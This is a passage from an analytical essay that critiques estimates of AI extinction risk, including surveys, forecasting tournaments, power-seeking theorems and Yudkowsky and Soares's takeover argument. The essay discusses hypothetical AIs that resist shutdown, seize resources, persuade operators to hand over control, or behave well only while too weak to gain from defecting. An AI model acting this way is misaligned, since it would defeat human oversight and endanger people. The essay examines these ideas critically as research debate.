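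| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Chance of extinction, given that none has happened | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
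| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |

He combined the classes in different ways and got chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

The average for new species is more than 1,200 times the average for known extinction threats, and the species figure depends on which species one counts. Alexander used the same analogy, but he looked at about a dozen successions among human ancestors and got 93% using Laplace's rule. Freitas-Groff looked at large animals after humans arrived, mammals in general, and island birds after invasive mammals arrived, and got less than 7%. Humanity might resemble a rival human species that needed the same food and land, or it might resemble an average mammal. To choose between them, a forecaster has to say what goals the AI would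 have and how far they would conflict with ours, which is already the beginning of a model of AI.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Estimates of 10% and 0.01% have an ordinary average of about 5%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.3%. For new species, Freitas-Groff's geometric mean is 0.52%, about a thirteenth of the figure in the table. He also made at least one mistake, because his geometric mean for AI systems so far is 0.139%, which is higher than the highest estimate in that class, and an average can't exceed the highest value it includes.

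His other result is that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans, with averages of about 16% to 26%. The classes here include the share of resources that governments and companies control, the share that humans took from other species, and the share of work that machines could automate. These figures are expected shares, not probabilities of takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything, or a near certainty that it controls a fifth, which need not be a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff suggests that the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, lies between his extinction figures and his control figures, but the control figures can't serve as an upper limit unless we know which of these two situations they describe.

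Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which classes a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, and it counts somewhat against both very high and very low estimates. Most of his classes don't support a risk above 50%, so someone with a higher estimate, like Yampolskiy, needs to explain what makes AI so different from everything in the table. Someone whose estimate is 0.01% or below has to rely on asteroids and supernovae, which don't plan as an AI might.

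### What a frequency gives by itself

The estimate from earlier inventions is the closest of these to a pure frequency argument. No invention has killed humanity, so after n of them Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1/(n + 2). Freitas-Groff used a variant that starts from a different assumption about the unknown rate (a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior) and gives

0.5/(n + 1),

or roughly half as much when n is large. His lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to about 81 separate inventions, and his highest, 6.33%, to about seven broad categories of invention. The history is the same in both cases, but sorting it into fewer groups raises the answer tenfold.

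Counting years makes the weakness plainer. According to Laplace's rule, if something hasn't happened in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is

m/(n + m + 1).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from how long it has gone without happening, so the result depends on the starting date. AI has been a field of research since 1956 and has not caused human extinction in those 70 years, so the rule gives a chance of 50/121, or about 41%, that it will in the next 50. *Homo sapiens* has avoided extinction from any cause for roughly 300,000 years, and starting from there gives 50/300,051, or about 0.017%. The first estimate is high only because 70 years is a short record for a 50-year forecast. The rule would give about the same estimate for extinction by hovercraft, which also date from the 1950s, but people don't worry about that because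 they know what hovercraft do.

### Polling researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 its staff wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading venues the year before, and offered them $50 each to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those reached. The main question was how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

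Some respondents got a randomly chosen variant of the question. The median stayed at 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years", but rose to 10% when it gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause of the same outcome. The median for this narrower question should have been no higher, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could bring about the catastrophe. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, and people who had already worked through the possible causes would not have needed the reminder.

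Wording had a larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about extinction by AI in different ways and got answers that differed by a factor of almost a million. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but nobody tested this by showing them such examples.

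The median estimates for extinction stayed at 5% and 10% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the date at which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Anyone using even a crude model in which less time to prepare means more danger would have raised their estimate, unless they had also become more hopeful about safety research.

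AI Impacts collected answers for the newest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the response rate fell to 10%, and 1,580 people remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake. The median on the main question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. A modest shift in opinion could have produced the whole doubling, because people favour round numbers and the median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher. In 2023 between 41% and 51% had done so, depending on the wording, and in the new edition 51% did across all three wordings.

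Many people suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer these surveys. Katja Grace, who leads them, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few people can have quit because extinction came up. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners can't have produced the result. A bias among the 85% who didn't respond remains possible, but it would have to be enormous to account for all the reported worry. If 45% of respondents gave 10% or more, and nonrespondents were only half as likely to do so, about 26% of the whole group would still give 10% or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*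 (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility of a bias in the other direction, since people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to work in the field.

However, if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everybody else, as Grace's evidence suggests, then thinking about the subject has little effect on the median. Respondents may be choosing a number to express "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

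Other samples give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at a Harvard event that used an adapted form of the AI Impacts question. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, so the poll is weak evidence of what other people think. In interviews with current and former laboratory staff, released in 2026 by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. These answers are also weak evidence of wider opinion. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and says that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý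 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report.

Researchers have also polled experts about lesser disasters, and the results are easily mistaken for estimates of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. The study's definition of a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

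Grace gives two reasons for publishing such guesses. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys refute that. Second, governments have to bet on the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore these aggregates. That goes too far, because the first reason is sound whether or not the researchers forecast well. The second is weaker, since Grace herself says that the forecasts are rough and are a reason for dedicated analysis more than for acting on the exact numbers.

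### Polling language models

In November 2026, Julian Kauk, a psychologist in Jena, put the main AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each setting (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He asked for a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers in 2023. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

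The agreement among the models is less impressive because they did not reach their answers separately. They were trained on much of the same text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the training that developers use to make models behave well. The exact match with the newest AI Impacts median is probably a coincidence, at least for most of the models, because half of them had come out by early March 2026 and AI Impacts published that median in September. But 10% was a familiar figure long before then. Hinton endorsed the same figure on the BBC in September 2026, but for extinction within a decade. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

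Two of Kauk's results could mean that the models do more than repeat what people have written. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) gave 7.0%, and one priced at $16 gave 13.2%. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so perhaps better reasoning leads to a higher estimate. Models that reasoned for longer also gave a higher upper limit. But longer reasoning hardly changed their best estimate, which is odd if they were working the answer out from evidence. The more expensive models may also have absorbed more text by people who worry about AI.

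A language model that repeats its training text would give the same 10% whether superintelligence would turn out to be easy or impossible to control, as long as the books, surveys and forum posts were the same. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule the answer is no reason to revise an estimate of the risk. Kauk proposes testing whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs that test, his study is good evidence about what people have written but almost none about extinction.

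### A tournament

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to get more careful answers by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records on questions such as elections and wars) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and call the tournament the best-run exercise of its kind. For extinction by AI before 2100, the AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

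FRI reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. In a follow-up study, it found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that extend well beyond AI. Consistent with this, the participants' written reasons contained little quantitative modelling, especially of what would happen once powerful AI existed. Some imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined one that cooled the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally killed everyone, or one that left for space because there are more resources there. A participant who already believes that the world usually copes with its problems has no particular reason to abandon that belief after hearing such a story.

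If a few months of paid argument barely move either group, the tournament's median depends mostly on who joined, though stubbornness might explain some of the lack of movement. With twice as many AI experts, the tournament would have produced a higher overall figure even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that recruitment pushes the numbers up, because people who worry about extinction are drawn both to AI safety and to forecasting. But they haven't shown that the estimates are too high overall, because they leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They do this, again, because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI.

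The organisers also couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay. So they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. Researchers had tested this method on questions such as the effects of Covid policies, and its forecasts were as good as those from the usual methods. It works if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and the truth is also the best guide to what others will say. For extinction by AI, effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. FRI has also published the medians of 3% and 0.38%, which give participants in the next tournament an easier guide to what others will say. Their forecasts could therefore converge on those figures even if nobody had learned anything.

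### Whether a good record can replace an explanation

A forecaster's good record is a reason to trust her unexplained forecasts only on questions that take similar skills. If she has called 50 elections correctly, it is sensible to listen to her about the next one even if she can't describe her method. But if she announces that aliens will land within a year, her record is no reason to believe her. Superforecasters have good records, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that research has found that experts in a subject tend to forecast worse than trained forecasters. These are reasons to trust superforecasters more than AI experts about extinction only if their skills carry over to that question. They earned their records on questions where the past is a decent guide and where they soon learned whether they were right.

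Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a record would be no help even if skill did carry over, because the usual ways of grading forecasts hardly notice when someone exaggerates a rare danger. Two scoring rules are common. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, the Brier score is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and a higher score is better. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and practically 0, and their logarithmic scores are −0.01 and practically 0. The first person has given a probability 10,000 times as high and pays almost nothing for it. If the disaster does happen, the logarithmic scores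 are −4.6 and −13.8, and someone who had called it impossible would score minus infinity.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. Their footnote is more accurate, because both scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who finds 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% equally believable should therefore report about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a source of inflation. It's hard to see why, because someone betting on a coin drawn at random from three with those chances of landing heads would also use 3.4%. However, the single figure doesn't show that nearly all of it comes from the 10%.

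Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from a thought experiment that a systematic tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Two forecasters, F and G, each assess a different set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability and report it, except that G never goes below 1%. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability under 1%, and on those events G loses about 0.01 under the logarithmic scoring rule. F's average lead is therefore about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But a forecaster's average score also varies by chance, depending on which events happen, by about √(0.1/N), where N is the number of forecasts. With a million forecasts that is about 0.0003, three times F's lead. It would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, where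 the lead is smaller still.

The conclusion is too strong, because most of the hundred million forecasts are needed only to cancel out luck that a better test would avoid. If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and luck on those questions affects both equally. The difference between their logarithmic scores then has an average of about 0.000025 per question and a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the number required is

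(1.645 × 0.005/0.000025)² ≈ 108,000,

where 1.645 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The Brier rule needs a similar number. If the organiser asks only about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions will do. G expects ten of those events to happen, and about five do.

A bigger exaggeration is easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, they should expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An organiser could assemble 300 questions about events such as dam failures and coups in stable countries, although nobody would know their true probabilities in advance.

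A forecaster who passed that test would have shown good judgement about dams and coups, but could still be wrong about AI by a factor of a thousand. The obstacle is therefore the same as in the example of the aliens. A patient organiser could collect enough forecasts, but could not collect 300 independent cases of humanity meeting a superintelligence.

Questions about AI itself are closer to the question of extinction. FRI now runs a panel that asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and checks their accuracy over time. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, it also asked in spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The groups disagree enough that checking their predictions can show which group is more accurate. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the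 experts did in 71% of the forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories did.

Forecasting AI progress correctly would support only part of a P(doom), though. Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, another gives it 20%, and both put the chance of extinction at 5% if it arrives. Their totals are 4% and 1%, and a few years of results on AI progress might show which is closer. Now suppose both give superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving, but one puts the chance of extinction after arrival at 0.5% and the other at 50%. Their totals are 0.4% and 40%, and both could forecast progress perfectly until superintelligence arrives.

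## Arguments meant to hold however the AI is built

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think they can predict what it would do without precedents and without knowing how anyone will build it. Their argument relies only on the AI being far more capable than humans and having aims that humans did not choose. If they are right, a high P(doom) doesn't require a mechanistic model, because almost any mechanism would lead to the same outcome.

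### Predicting the winner without the moves

Their usual illustration is chess. It appears in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an older essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, where he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

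Chess players can even put a number on the prediction. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, has a rating of around 2850, and estimates for recent versions of Stockfish are around 3550. The gap of 700 points gives Stockfish an expected score of about 98%. (The figure is rough, because engines and people seldom play each other in rated games.)

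That 98% depends on three features of chess. The game is known, so everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The players' goals are opposed, so whatever is good for Stockfish is bad for Carlsen. The ratings measure the gap in strength from the results of thousands of games. Yudkowsky acknowledges needing some of this. He writes that he can predict Garry Kasparov's results because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do, and that he has to know his friend wants him to catch the flight.

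A superintelligence's goal is unknown. The book's website claims only that a smarter AI is more likely to reach whatever destination it is steering toward. A passenger who knows that the driver is skilled, but not where he is going, can't conclude that they will end up at the airport. Unlike chess, the real world also doesn't force one side to lose. And nobody has measured how much more capable than humanity a superintelligence would be, because none exists.

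The starting position matters as well. A forum essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, points out that the chess program AlphaZero is superhuman only when both sides begin with the same pieces. The essay puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and a pawn at about 200 points, so starting without its queen would reduce it to roughly 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then have an expected score of 99.7%. Converting pieces into rating points is an extrapolation, but the argument about unequal starts is a good one. Humans would begin with the armies, factories and power stations, although an AI, unlike a chess program, might persuade them to hand some of these over.

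The example therefore supports the claim that an AI will probably prevail if its aims conflict with human survival and its lead is large enough to outweigh its starting disadvantages. Chess provides no evidence about how likely such a conflict is. Even if we use Stockfish's 98% as the chance that the AI prevails, the total risk is about 10% if the chance of conflict is 10%, and about 88% if it is 90%.

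### From any goal to extinction

The rest of the case has to explain why there would be a conflict. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes three ways of predicting what a superintelligence would want. One could know which goal its designers had succeeded in giving it, or know the human brain from which they had copied it. Failing both, one could work out which intermediate aims would serve almost any goal. Only this last method promises to work for an AI about which we know next to nothing. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, developed it in 2008, Bostrom refined it, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it in their book. Put together, the argument is:

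1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, at humanity's expense if necessary.
3. Training does not give an AI the goals its developers intend.
4. Humans could not stop a superintelligence that pursued other goals.
5. So if anyone builds a superintelligence, it will probably destroy humanity.

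Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is a good answer to people who assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be kind. But it is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't show how easy any particular goal would be to instil. A human could also devote a lifetime to counting sand, but hardly anyone does. How often AIs end up with strange goals depends on how developers build the AIs.

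The premise also assumes that the AI has a final goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine that plays chess, manages your finances and directs air traffic would have to want anything. In an interview with Richard Hanania (*Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*), the economist Robin Hanson suggests that anyone worried about AIs with goals can use versions without them, and says that most useful software already has none. The usual reply, which Christian Tarsney (2025) gives in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is that people will build agents anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. This is very plausible, but it is a forecast about which designs companies will choose.

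### What the theorems prove

The second premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different goals would tend to share certain intermediate aims. Omohundro called these aims "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom lists five: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares these aims to refuelling, which nearly all drivers have to do wherever they are going. An AI that was indifferent to us, rather than hostile, could still want our resources.

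Bostrom argues that because these things would help with most goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow replies that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and amass resources first. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the argument for extinction also requires the AI to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and almost nobody tries to take over the world.

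Researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between the states of a small artificial world, receives a reward in each state, and always makes the best possible choice. The rewards stand in for its goal. They define the power of a state s as

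Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onward, γ is the weight it gives to each later step compared with the one before, and E is the average over all the goals the agent might have.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room that leads to three other states, in any of which it can stay forever. Let each reward be a random number between 0 and 1. The power of shutdown is the average of one such number, 1/2, and the power of the room is the average of the highest of three, 3/4. An agent that cares mainly about the distant future will choose shutdown only if that state has the highest reward of the four, which happens one time in four. If the room led to 99 such states, the agent would choose shutdown one time in a hundred. The theorem is more general and doesn't need the rewards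 to be spread evenly. It shows that, of all the ways to swap a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the option that leaves more open as favour the other.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would gather resources at the expense of others. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI does nothing but count sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the room still leads to three, then by the same counting, the agent goes to Dreamland 99.7% of the time. Either this would work, and the danger has an easy remedy, or a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, and the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

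Thorstad's last objection is his strongest. The theorem counts the goals an agent could have had, but developers don't pick goals at random. He imagines a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street. The person could also rob, blackmail or murder her, so most ways of shuffling the person's values would favour a crime. Adding more crimes to the list would increase that majority without making the person any more dangerous.

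A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to agents that don't choose perfectly, as long as changing some parameter can redirect them toward different outcomes. This answers the objection that no real AI is an ideal optimiser, but not Thorstad's objection, because the theorem still doesn't specify how training will set the parameter.

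Tarsney offers a partial defence. He drops most of the assumptions about rewards and counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves that an agent with random goals will tend to choose power in several senses of the word, but also that no ranking by power can cover every choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with all the others should take the first position, because it can then avoid the bad outcome for certain rather than with a chance of 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about no other should take the second, because its chance of getting that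 outcome is then 3/12 rather than 1/9. To predict which choice is more common, one has to know how common each kind of goal is.

Tarsney argues that this problem mostly disappears if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any goal would make such power attractive unless the AI's prospects were already very good or it would lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many competing powers, convergence is much less informative. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings.

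Gallow tests Bostrom's list by imagining an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that the agent is biased only toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the bias toward preserving desires, arguing that an agent that abandons its goal isn't being irrational. A choice can also be unlikely even when the agent is biased toward it in Gallow's sense. For example, an agent with 100 options that picks one of them 2% of the time is biased toward that option.

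*The Veto Variable* (2026), a recent reply to Gallow, tries to derive an AI's incentive to resist human control without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It concedes that a direction without a magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction". Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who have some sympathy for the worry about AI, make a similar concession. They point out that states seek power but don't obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people living in them. So convergence gives a reason for concern about AIs with unknown goals, but the strength of that reason depends on what else those AIs value, which the theorems don't specify.

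### Growing a machine

Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle what AIs would value with the third premise. They argue that developers grow a modern AI rather than writing it line by line. Developers do this by gradient descent, a procedure that gradually adjusts billions of numbers to improve the system's performance on its training data. Nobody can tell from the resulting numbers what goals the system has. Humanity therefore doesn't have to understand intelligence to produce machines more intelligent than itself, and they write that such a machine's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

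The claim about growing machines answers the common objection that a lack of theory shows superintelligence is far off. People bred wolves into dogs without knowing any genetics. But the claim also makes the argument depend on how AI is built. According to the page on instrumental convergence, AIs can end up with an enormous variety of goals "at least if they’re built with current methods". That qualification limits the premise to current methods, so somebody who expects superintelligence to come from a different method has no reason to accept it.

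The main support for the premise is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. This would have been hard to predict from what evolution was selecting for, and the book argues that what developers train AIs to do will be just as poor a guide to what the AIs will want.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between evolution and gradient descent. They have an interest in the matter because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, but their objection should still be judged on its merits. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds under a gigabyte of information and none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in the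 network. They think gradient descent is more like learning in a human brain, where they argue that you do get what you train for. For example, someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Gradient descent does have much finer control than evolution, but it controls only what affects performance in training, so two sets of goals that produce the same behaviour there will score equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could lead a chatbot to act friendly during training, and that these goals might lead to very different behaviour once the AI has more power. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison the office. But we dismiss that idea because we know a great deal about coworkers, mostly from sharing their biology. The example of lending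 has the same weakness. Children absorb their culture's morals partly because evolution gave them brains that do so, and an AI may or may not resemble them in this.

Training on human writing might supply some of the resemblance, and Thorstad thinks it does. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the plan to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave the correct moral reasons. He infers that AIs this good at understanding instructions are unlikely to misread them so badly. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it, which the first premise allows. An answer in a chat is also weak evidence about how an agent will act, especially given reports of agents acting maliciously. But Thorstad is right that the argument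 needs a large error, because an AI whose goals are only slightly wrong, such as one that cares a little too much about green tea, wouldn't kill anyone.

Evolution shows that a training process can produce goals no one would have predicted from its target. It doesn't show that gradient descent will nearly always do so, or that the resulting goals will be bad enough to cause human extinction. Both depend on the training method, so an argument that ignores the method can't establish either.

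### One try

For the last premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their ideas only before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Once it is, the ideas have to work on the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure.

Barnett and colleagues don't see why the change should be so sudden. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. If AIs go through a long stage like that, people can notice problems and correct them, as OpenAI did over successive versions of GPT. The book compares slow progress to raising dragons, which will kill you when they grow up, however long that takes. The analogy doesn't prove anything, but it illustrates a real difficulty. If an AI behaves well only while it is too weak to gain from behaving badly, a longer period of weakness will give its developers more tests without making the tests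 more revealing. Whether an AI would behave that way depends, again, on how training has shaped it.

Hanson has a different objection, and he puts the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1%. He says innovations have usually made a modest difference to one place or industry, so it would be astonishing if a single project outgrew the entire world before anyone could react and its priorities changed completely along the way. Corporations are already far more capable than any individual, and they improve themselves, but slowly and under pressure from competitors. A million comparable AIs would likewise have to take each other into account, though they might also combine against us, as the dragons do. The fourth premise therefore depends on either one AI getting far ahead or many AIs taking the same side, and the argument doesn't establish which of these will happen, if either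 does.

### Judging safety before there is a design

LeCun objects to all arguments of this kind. In 2023 he told the BBC that asking how to make superintelligent AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. On this view, there is nothing to assess until engineers have at least a basic design that could plausibly reach human-level intelligence.

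LeCun has a good point but overstates it. His objection counts against estimates of the risk, including his own of less than 0.01%, much more than against warnings about it. In 1930 an engineer could have said that a jet aircraft would carry fuel that burns, and that it would come down if its engines failed. Both hazards apply to almost any design and would have been worth thinking about early. But the engineer couldn't have said how many flights in a million would crash. LeCun might answer that engineers won't deploy a design they can't control, but that is a prediction about people that is supposed to hold whatever they build.

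In a forum post, *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* (2025), Oscar Davies criticized Yudkowsky and Soares for not describing a design. He objected that they declare machines will become superintelligent without examining how computers work or whether what computers do could amount to intelligence. He argued that AI finds correlations in data and that there is no evidence this can produce original ideas. A commenter, Alexander Herwix, replied that the book argues for a conditional claim, as its title makes clear, and that it would be ironic for a book against building these machines to include instructions. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, defended Davies, arguing that the book's call for a worldwide halt to development makes sense only if superintelligence is fairly likely and fairly near.

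Herwix is right about the title and Bouchard is right about the policy, because the case for a halt depends on both how dangerous superintelligence would be and when anyone could build it. Davies's own argument is weaker, because calling what an AI does "correlation" doesn't set a limit on its abilities. Stockfish only does arithmetic on numbers that represent chess positions, but nobody could tell from that description that it will beat Carlsen. Bouchard also makes LeCun's objection that safety work can't begin until we know which technology AI will use. That objection is weaker if current methods lead to superintelligence, since researchers can study those now.

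### What a deep theory owes in advance

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about when to trust a general theory of this kind, in 2008 posts on a shared blog that were later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson held that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so we should first test them on familiar things, where we can find out whether they work, and use only the ones that pass to think about the distant future. As an economist, he preferred to rely on theories of growth and innovation. Yudkowsky replied that past data often fit several abstractions that give different predictions about the new case.

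Computer chips illustrate his reply. For decades their power doubled about every two years. That record fits a rule that power doubles every two calendar years, but it fits equally well a rule that power doubles with every two years of thinking by the chips' designers. The two rules give the same predictions as long as the designers are human. Once the designers are programs running on the chips, each doubling speeds up their thinking, so the second rule predicts that the next doubling will come sooner. An abstraction that passes Hanson's test in familiar conditions may therefore still fail in new ones. But this doesn't support Yudkowsky's abstractions in particular. It implies that nobody should be confident about the new case, including Yudkowsky, whose confidence Hanson had questioned.

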